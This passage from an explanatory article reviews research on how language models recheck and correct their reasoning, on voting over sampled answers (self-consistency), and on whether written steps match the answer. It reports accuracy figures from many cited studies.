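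Kang and colleagues also found more rechecking on easier problems. Magistral Small gave 9.3 candidate answers per chain on Math500 and 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024. Six of the eight models showed this pattern. The other two, gpt-oss-20b and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gave slightly more candidates on AIME. The researchers see a mismatch between effort and difficulty. But rechecks of easy problems are shorter, at about 400 tokens each for Qwen3-8B on Math500 compared with 1,100 on AIME 2024, and they may be more likely to succeed.

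### Learning from rechecks and cutting them short

Training on chains full of rechecks makes models more accurate, which is puzzling if rechecks rarely change an answer. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took correct chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six datasets by cutting the chains off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset. Every dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest chains covered only about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

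Training on the longest versions of chains written by Qwen3-8B raised accuracy by 4.05 percentage points more than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference and later reflections for 0.3. With chains from DeepSeek-R1, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflections for 1.15. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points and the contribution of reflections by 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers suggest that a chain with many rechecks shows the model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it get new problems right on the first try.

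Varying the share of training chains that contained a successful correction, from none to all, made no clear difference. After a wrong candidate, a trained model's next candidate was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the share. Examples of successful corrections evidently didn't teach these small models to correct their own answers.

Stopping a model's reasoning early shows how much its rechecks contribute to accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. Qwen3-8B then used 30% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. When a second small model decided from the question alone whether to wait until the third candidate, Qwen3-8B used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy.

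A loss of 3.8 points means about a quarter more wrong answers. On Math500, errors more than doubled, from 13 to 28. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell below that of the first candidate answers, so the detector probably cut some chains off too soon, and not all of the loss comes from missing rechecks. Still, anyone who wants a correct answer has reason to let the model finish.

### Rechecking a step

A model can also recheck a step before it answers the whole question. A correction at this stage improves the first answer, so it counts as part of the first try in the experiments above.

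Long and colleagues examined these earlier checks in chains from four models. They used GPT-5 to identify the steps in which a model comments on its own reasoning. These steps often made up a third or more of the chain. GPT-5 then sorted them into rethinks, which change the approach, and rechecks, which test a result already obtained. In Qwen3-8B's chains, 40% to 58% of these steps were rechecks, with higher shares on the easier tests. Across the tests, 85% to 95% of rechecks changed nothing.

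In one chain of thought, a model counts the numbers up to 2,003 that share no factor with a given number. It redoes the divisions, additions and subtractions, marks each as correct, and confirms its total of 1,233. It then begins another check of whether the answer makes sense.

A human annotator labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 89% of them. The annotator found 482 rechecks, of which 54 (11%) corrected something. The labelling rules put rechecks that confirm a right result in the same category as those that overlook an error, so the counts don't measure how often rechecks catch existing mistakes. The proportion also depends on the problems and how the rechecks were selected. When the researchers collected 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, GPT-5 labelled about 30% of them as corrective.

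To find out what the rechecks were worth, Long and colleagues interrupted them. Whenever a detector recognised the start of a recheck, they inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. In a gentler version, they first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in their collection and intervened only if more than 80% of those had changed nothing. The changes below are averages over five tests:

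| Model | Accuracy with no intervention | Change when all detected rechecks were interrupted | Change when only unpromising ones were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | −1.4 points | +0.5 points |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | −1.7 points | +0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | −2.5 points | −0.9 points |

Interrupting every detected recheck shortened the chains by 11% to 13%, and the selective version shortened them by 8% to 9%. (The abstract reports reductions of up to 20.3% for the selective method, but the results table gives that figure for full suppression and 16.8% for the selective method.) Gains of half a point could be noise. The losses in the middle column are also small, but they occurred in all three models, which suggests that a minority of rechecks are useful. Some models also resumed checking despite the inserted sentence, so the experiment may understate the value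 of rechecks.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. In one example, a model adding up a molecular weight writes 16 + 13 = 31, questions it, and replaces it with 16 + 29 = 45. When models explicitly corrected an intermediate step like this, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%, though this means that most of the steps they changed were already right.

### Planting an error

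Natural errors are scarce and hard to locate, so many researchers insert their own. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted a mistake, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued as though it had written the altered text. In a second version, the altered opening came from a different model. These are the scores on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems:

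| Model | Normal accuracy | Error planted in its own opening | Error planted in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

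DeepSeek-R1 lost only 7 points when the error was in its own opening. The other six models lost 62 points on average, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' description of self-correction as robust across models. The small models lost the most. QwQ, the other reasoning model, recovered much better from errors in its own opening than from errors in someone else's. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's habit of checking depends on a familiar style of writing.

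Some of these errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the planted text changes this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B noticed the discrepancy and used the correct rate. It could do this by comparing two numbers in the text, a kind of check that the small models in *The Validation Gap* did easily. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their method may make recovery artificially simple.

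### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model treats an error differently when it appears in the model's own text. The simplest items pair a trivial question with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, or C as the letter after A. The same wrong answer, in identical wording, is placed either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. One model explained that the answer is 2 when 1 + 1 = 3 was in the user's message, but ended its reply without comment when the error was in its own turn.

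The benchmark has 286 trivial items, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder solutions containing genuine errors that other language models had made. Let A_user be the share of items on which a model reaches the right final answer when the error is in the user's message, and A_model the share when the error is in the model's own turn. Then

blind spot = 1 − A_model / A_user

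The blind spot is 0 when the model reaches the right answer equally often whether the error is in the user's text or its own, and 1 when it never recovers from an error in its own text. Tsui also sets it to 0 if A_user is zero. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer on 99.7% of the trivial items when the error was in the user's text and 42.7% when the error was in its own, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 57%.

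Fourteen openly downloadable models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. For every 100 errors they could correct in a user's message, they left roughly 64 or 65 uncorrected in their own text. This count is approximate because the formula compares overall success rates in the two conditions and doesn't track each item across them.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn. The average success rates were:

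| Items | Error in user's message | Error in model's own turn | Own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| GSM8K solutions | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would bring it from 64.5% down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't start correcting them.

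The experiment's design limits what users can conclude from this. A model can end its turn after "The answer is 3", whereas a user's message always needs a reply. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from stopping too soon, which "Wait" prevents by forcing the model to continue. Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Also, every item contains an error, so the experiment can't measure how often "Wait" leads a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one (the break rate).

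### Why reasoning models do better

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were negative, meaning that the model handled errors slightly better in its own text than in text from others. Llama 3.3 70B had a blind spot of 69% on the GSM8K items, while the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains had one of −3%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way improved less on the trivial questions, which are the closest in the benchmark to simple arithmetic and spelling. Its blind spot on those was still 49%.

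Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In the datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning chains, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. After training on 5,306 such chains, nearly all about subjects other than mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B had a 76% smaller blind spot.

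Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also shrink when a model gets worse at correcting users' errors. On the trivial questions, Llama's success rate rose from 14% to 62% on its own errors but fell from 80% to 68% on users' errors, which brought the blind spot down to 9%. If its success rate on users' errors had stayed at 80%, the blind spot would have been 22%.

The models' activations also differed depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's own. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the user-error pattern raised its success at correcting its own GSM8K errors from 2% to as much as 31%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it probably works in another way.

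### Planted errors and natural ones

The first group of studies found that rechecks seldom change an answer, while the planted-error studies found that models can recover from many mistakes. Both findings can hold if the rechecked chains usually contain no error. They still conflict for chains in which the model has made an error, and the evidence suggests that models correct planted errors more easily than their own.

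Tsui also tested natural errors by showing three small models their own earlier mistakes in a user's message. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them, whereas Llama 3.1 8B had corrected 65% of the planted GSM8K errors under the same condition. The comparison is imperfect because the natural errors came from different and often harder problems, but moving an error into the user's message clearly doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Tsui therefore says that the 64.5% isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

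In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in chains of thought for GSM8K problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, they gave the right final answer after the chain had reached a wrong one. In one case, the chain concluded $20, but the model correctly answered $18. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 43% of the planted mistakes.

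Without planted errors, such silent recoveries almost disappeared. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its chains and gave the right answer anyway in 1.9%. Phan and colleagues report this 1.9% of all problems as the recovery rate, but as a share of the chains that went wrong, the rate is 11%. For the other three models, it is between 5% and 9%. These rates are still far below 55%, but some of the gap must arise because planted errors mostly fall in problems the model can solve, while natural errors cluster in problems that are hard for it.

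In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked four-digit multiplications. Some of the examples contained a planted error, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, followed by a statement that the sum was wrong and the correct sum, 96,252. The researchers then gave the models unfinished solutions that stopped right after an error. The error was either planted or made by another model that had the same starting point but had trained only on correct solutions.

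Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural errors made by a sibling model. Qwen2.5-Math recognised 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but its correction rate fell from 99% on planted errors to 40% on natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, Qwen repeated the original wrong result.

The natural errors were of a familiar kind. When Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 planted alternatives for each of 100 natural errors per model, at least 95% of the natural errors exactly matched one of their alternatives. The two groups differed in where the errors occurred. A program plants a wrong carry at a random place, where the model can usually add correctly. A natural error occurs where a model with much the same training has just added wrongly, and the recheck then relies on the same faulty addition. This is the best evidence here that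 natural errors are harder to correct because the recheck shares their cause. However, it comes from very small models, and the natural and planted errors came from different problems.

### Separating the explanations

A better experiment would compare natural and planted errors at the same step of the same problem. Four-digit multiplication would suit it well, as would counting letters in long random strings. The researchers would collect chains in which a model makes an error and prepare three versions of each, all stopping at that step: one with the model's own wrong value, one with a different wrong value of similar size, and one with the right value.

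The model would then continue each version many times, both with a recheck and with the recheck blocked. *FoE* (2026) defines a useful starting point for these continuations: all the text before a reflection begins. Comparing continuations from the same text would show what the recheck adds. The version with the right value would give the break rate, which the planted-error studies mostly lack.

The possible explanations predict different fix rates:

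| Why rechecks rarely change an answer | The model's own error | A different error at the same step |
|---|---|---|
| There is usually nothing to correct | Often fixed | Often fixed |
| The recheck repeats the cause of the error | Rarely fixed | Often fixed |
| The model can't do this step reliably at all | Rarely fixed | Rarely fixed |

The last two rows may be hard to tell apart, since a model that always adds two numbers wrongly would replace a planted error with its own usual wrong answer. The researchers would have to record which value the model writes as well as whether it is right. They could also move each version into a user's message, as Tsui did, to see whether the model corrects its own errors more easily there.

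## Sampling several answers and taking the most common

GPT-Live-1 repeated its wrong count to Husk within a single conversation, but repetition is better evidence when the model can't see its earlier answers. Self-consistency is a method of asking a model the same question several times in separate runs, at a temperature above zero, and keeping the most common answer. The model doesn't have to judge its own work, because the method uses only the level of agreement between answers.

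Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and the question, so that it writes a chain of thought.
2. Sample m replies independently.
3. Ignore the reasoning, read off the final answers a₁ to aₘ, and choose the most common one.

As a formula, the chosen answer is

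argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if reply i gave the answer a and 0 if it didn't. The sum counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the highest count.

The researchers reasoned that correct solutions to a problem often take different routes to the same answer, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 56.5% for a single greedy answer. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. These models are now several generations old, but voting is still a standard way to improve a model's accuracy without retraining it.

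### What a vote adds

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample is right with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Taking the most common of five answers therefore raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 68%. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues calculate in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) that reaching 90% takes about 40 samples.

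With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, provided the wrong ones scatter. Here are three imaginary questions, with ties broken at random:

| How the samples divide | One sample right | Vote of 5 right | Vote of 41 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 40% on one wrong answer | 60% | 68% | 90% |
| 40% right, 10% on each of six wrong answers | 40% | 60% | 99% |
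| 40% right, 60% on one wrong answer | 40% | 32% | 10% |

A single sample is equally accurate in the last two rows, but voting is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote is right falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much voting will help. A model that is right 60% of the time on two-answer questions might have a 60% chance on every question, in which case enough votes will bring its accuracy close to 100%. But if it always gets the same 60 questions in 100 right and the other 40 wrong, voting changes nothing. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as votes are added, accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the model's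 most common answer is right.

The same work gives a formula for how much a set of votes is worth when they tend to be right or wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between votes, N votes carry as much weight as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 40 samples are worth about two independent votes, and no number of samples is worth more than two. The samples for any single question are still independent draws. The correlation arises because some questions are easy for the model and others are hard.

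Voting works best on small steps that a model usually gets right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a separate vote for each move of a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves, and finished without a mistake. If each attempt at a move were wrong 1% of the time, a vote of five independent attempts would be wrong about once in 100,000 moves, and larger votes would reduce the risk further. A few moves in the experiment took far more rounds of voting than the rest because their errors were correlated.

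### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the most extreme kind of correlated error. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

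The researchers also tested semantic entropy, a standard detector of unreliable answers. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and it is zero when every answer falls in one group. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Its AUROC for self-consistent errors was below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, in six of eight combinations of model and question set.

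A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. This largely follows from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their perfect agreement, and models give some right answers with less than perfect agreement. Methods that don't compare samples also did worse, which is more informative. When Llama judged whether its own answer was true, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and for a probe trained on its activations it fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

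In the list-counting experiments described earlier, once Qwen 2.5 32B had written the first digit of its count for a list of eleven items, it gave "12" such a high probability that the most common of five sampled answers would be right only about 1% of the time.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used simulation in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to estimate how much agreement on wrong answers comes from such stable preferences. They took several batches of samples for each question, held one out, and used the rest to estimate how often the model gave each answer. Then they simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the agreement in simulated batches where the wrong answer won with the agreement in the held-out batch. In five openly downloadable models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement, both on AIME mathematics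 problems and on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond. A wrong consensus among 32 samples from these models is therefore what one would expect from 32 independent draws from one biased set of probabilities.

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on the science questions and 59% to 78% on AIME. The rest may not be specific to the model, since Zhang and colleagues more than accounted for it by letting the preferences vary from batch to batch. The GPT-4.1 data were also collected differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the collection procedure.

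### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make could be more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't test this well, since the two usually differ in training and often in size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off without any change to their parameters. Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, plus four other models for comparison. With each Qwen3 mode counted as a separate model, eight models answered each of 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers.

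To measure how alike the wrong answers are, Althoubi uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Take a problem with six wrong answers, so that n(n − 1) is 6 × 5 = 30:

- If all six are the same, C = 30/30 = 1.
- If three give one answer and three give another, C = (6 + 6)/30 = 0.4.
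- If all six are different, C = 0.

A high index is bad for voting, because wrong answers that coincide can outvote the right one. But this matters only on problems that the model often gets wrong. Althoubi therefore also measured a "danger zone", the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right:

| Test | Parameters | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Danger zone, reasoning off | Danger zone, reasoning on |
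|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| Math500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC (school competition) | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
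| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise about one time in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because both models worked on the same problems. Also, only six of the ten differences are statistically clear on their own.

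The index also covers different problems with and without reasoning. It can only be calculated for problems with at least two wrong answers, and on Math500 the 8-billion-parameter model had 117 of these without reasoning but only 25 with it. Those 25 could be problems with an especially tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine cases that had enough problems, by nearly as much as before. This is better evidence than the study's finding that the smaller model gave 339 distinct answers on Math500 with reasoning and 522 without, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong answers that could differ from each other.

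In every comparison, reasoning also reduced the share of problems in the danger zone, where a model is mostly wrong. The average fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. When a reasoning model is mostly wrong, its wrong answers are more likely to agree, but this happens on far fewer problems. On Math500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on average, both for the four reasoning models and for the four others. On danger-zone problems with at least one right sample, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. A lower rate is expected when wrong answers agree more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

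For Qwen3-8B on Math500, turning reasoning on raised accuracy about twice as much as voting did. Without reasoning, the model scored 84.4% with one sample and 89.4% with a vote of eight. With reasoning, one sample scored 94.8% and used about 5,250 tokens per problem, compared with roughly 9,600 for eight samples without reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on a long task made up of simple steps and found that a chain of thought improved accuracy substantially, while voting with as many tokens improved it only marginally.

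Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in Althoubi's data. On Math500, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 for the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and 0.95 to 0.96 with reasoning off. On the other four tests combined, it was 0.81 to 0.89. So more agreement usually means a better chance of being right, at least when the questions vary in difficulty and the model gets many of them right.

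### Hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using two small models without reasoning training and 64 samples per question:

| Model | Questions on which voting lowered the chance of a right answer | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

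Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but slightly raised the overall score. Suppose 20% of the samples are right on one question and 55% on another, and a single wrong answer is the most common on the first. A large vote takes accuracy on the first from 20% to nearly zero and on the second from 55% to nearly 100%, so the gain is larger than the loss. The percentages in the first column are therefore less alarming than they look, since the model would probably have got many of the harmed questions wrong anyway.

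The more serious problem for a user is that agreement didn't identify the questions the models were likely to get right. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, which is better than its overall score but still wrong nearly half the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than in its low-agreement group. Llama barely did better than the 25% expected from random guessing on these questions, so there was little knowledge for agreement to reveal.

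Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to take a full vote. The method was to draw eight samples, accept the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise take a full vote of 64. For Qwen, it scored 36.8%, practically the same as always taking the full vote, with 63% of the samples. However, it didn't avoid the questions on which voting lowers accuracy.

Voting only on some questions could, in principle, be more accurate than always voting and use less computation. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how well a perfect rule for choosing when to vote would do, for two models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on GSM8K and Math500. It would reach 109% to 174% of the accuracy of always taking five samples and voting, with 23% to 30% of the computation. But the rule uses the answer key to make that choice.

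Althoubi suggests that the concentration of errors explains why agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiment, but that can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. On multiple-choice questions, the position of the options can also cause problems. Althoubi describes an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The 48% is approximate because the students who collected the data didn't record the exact model versions. Shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list.

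Lucky guesses are another difficulty. Let a be a model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right. If the model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, then a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Gemma 3 12B scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond, where c, the chance of guessing right, is 25%. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only 18% of the answers, and more than half of its right answers were guesses. No measure based on the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so Althoubi calculates that even a perfect measure would have an AUROC of only about 0.74. Agreement scored 0.61, which looks weak partly because lucky guesses limit how high any measure can score on this test.

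### Giving confident answers more votes

A vote could give some samples more weight than others. In the two-answer example with 60% accuracy, if right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones, the vote would reach 90% accuracy with nine samples instead of about 40. It is difficult to find weights that favour right answers without already knowing which answers are right.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had nine models rate their own replies, then weighted each reply's vote by its rating. In the most successful version, the model marked each reply 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the weight depended on the probability it gave to "1". On average over four collections of reasoning questions, ten weighted samples did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones. With ten samples each, weighting the votes raised accuracy by a relative 1.1%, which would take a score of 70% to about 70.8%.

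Confidence ratings can match a model's accuracy overall and still be useless for weighting votes. If a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and rates its confidence in each answer at exactly those levels, its ratings are perfectly calibrated. But all the answers to any one question get the same weight, so the vote doesn't change. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The best rating method scored the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The method with the best-calibrated ratings did so in only 52.2%.

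Althoubi got a more negative result after testing seven ways of weighting votes, including one that combined six signals, such as reply length and token probabilities. Across eight models and five tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, only five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote chose a different answer from the plain vote in just 1.5% of cases, and was right in 56.3% of those.

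These results conflict less than they seem to. Taubenfeld and colleagues had about 17,000 questions and averaged over many models, so they could detect a gain of 1%. Althoubi's largest test had 500 problems, so the same gain would be about five more right answers, too few to detect in a single comparison. Althoubi's data therefore rule out large gains better than small ones. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) also claims to improve on plain voting, using 128 samples and giving more weight to the less uncertain ones.

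The probability of the answer's own token is a particularly poor weight. Wang and colleagues found that weighting PaLM-540B's votes by the probability of each whole reply, adjusted for length, made practically no difference on GSM8K (74.1%, compared with 74.4% for equal votes). Bahuguna found that when Qwen2.5-7B gave its choice of option as a single token, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next most probable one, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. By then the chain of thought has settled on an answer, so the last token only repeats it. In Althoubi's data for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer's tokens was even associated with wrong answers when reasoning was on and with correct answers when it was off.

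### Right answers that lose the vote

When the most common answer is wrong, the right one may still be among the samples. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) showed this with Google's Minerva models. The most common of 256 answers from Minerva 62B was right on 43.4% of problems in the MATH collection, while the right answer was among the five most common on 64.9%. Taking more samples soon stopped improving the vote, but the chance that at least one sample was right kept rising.

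A model that recognised its right answers could close this gap. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini answered each problem eight times, and at least one answer was right on 47 problems (54.7%). When the model chose among its own answers, it picked a right one on only 36. Voting didn't close the gap either. Jain also reports a larger gap for the better of the two models tested and takes this as a sign that the gap widens with ability, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

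Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, examined when it is safe to replace the most common answer. They tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 150 competition-mathematics questions. The most common of 16 sampled answers was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time. When the most common answer was wrong, the right answer was therefore among the samples in 43% of cases, and in the other 57% even a perfect judge could not have found it by choosing among them.

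They then gathered eight more attempts and replaced the winning answer only if enough of these agreed on a different one. With a threshold of five out of eight, more reasoning by the same model changed the answer in 1% of cases and raised accuracy by 0.74 percentage points. With a threshold of seven, it never changed the answer. When the winning answer was wrong, the extra attempts mostly split among several answers, but in 31% of these cases at least five of the eight repeated the wrong answer.

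Results were better when the model wrote eight programs to calculate the answer and a computer ran them. With a threshold of five matching results, this corrected 2.81 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned 0.67 right ones. Raising the threshold to six reduced the corrections to 2.59 and overturned no right votes. In a smaller comparison with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but when the model had to predict what the same programs would print, its predictions never overturned a vote. Running the programs changed the result on only five questions, but the comparison suggests that the benefit came from the actual calculation and not just from writing the problem as code.

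Both studies used mathematics problems with many possible answers, where a right answer among the samples usually means that the model found a way to solve the problem. A right letter count among the samples is weak evidence that the model can count, because there are few plausible counts to guess from. A program that picked a random number from 1 to 5 eight times would include the right count 83% of the time without looking at the word.

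### Letters, spelling and multiplication

Direct evidence about voting on letter counts, spelling and bare multiplication is thin. The closest result comes from Wang and colleagues, who asked models to join the last letters of several words, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk". The worked examples had two words and the test items four:

| Model | One greedy answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
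| LaMDA-137B | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| PaLM-540B | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 70.4% | 73.4% |

For PaLM-540B, voting removed about 15% of the errors on this task and 41% of those on GSM8K. We would expect this difference if letter errors repeat more often than reasoning errors, but the study didn't measure whether they do. We also can't tell from 2022 models how much voting would help a current one. Voting can't help when the right answer rarely comes up, as the first two rows show.

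Agreement is probably also weaker evidence when there are few plausible wrong answers. A miscount of the e's in "seventeen" will usually be two, three or five, so independent mistakes can easily match. A wrong product of two three-digit numbers has many more possible values, so five matching products should be better evidence than five matching letter counts. But the advantage may be smaller than that range suggests, because most of the errors Sato found in the largest Qwen2.5 model were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, which leaves only 20 likely wrong answers for each product.

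## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

Voting uses only the final answers, but people checking a chatbot's answer by eye often read the steps, and they accept the answer if the steps look right.

Steps can be right in two separate ways. They are valid if each one is correct and follows from the ones before it. They are faithful if they reflect the computation that produced the answer. Valid steps can also stop short of the answer, as in this invented reply to 127 × 82:

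127 × 80 = 10,160
127 × 2 = 254
Answer: 10,314

Both products are correct, but they add up to 10,414, not the answer given. A reader who checked only the two lines of working would miss the error, because it occurs between the working and the answer. GPT-Live-1 made a similar error with letters when it spelled "seventeen" correctly and then gave a wrong count of three.

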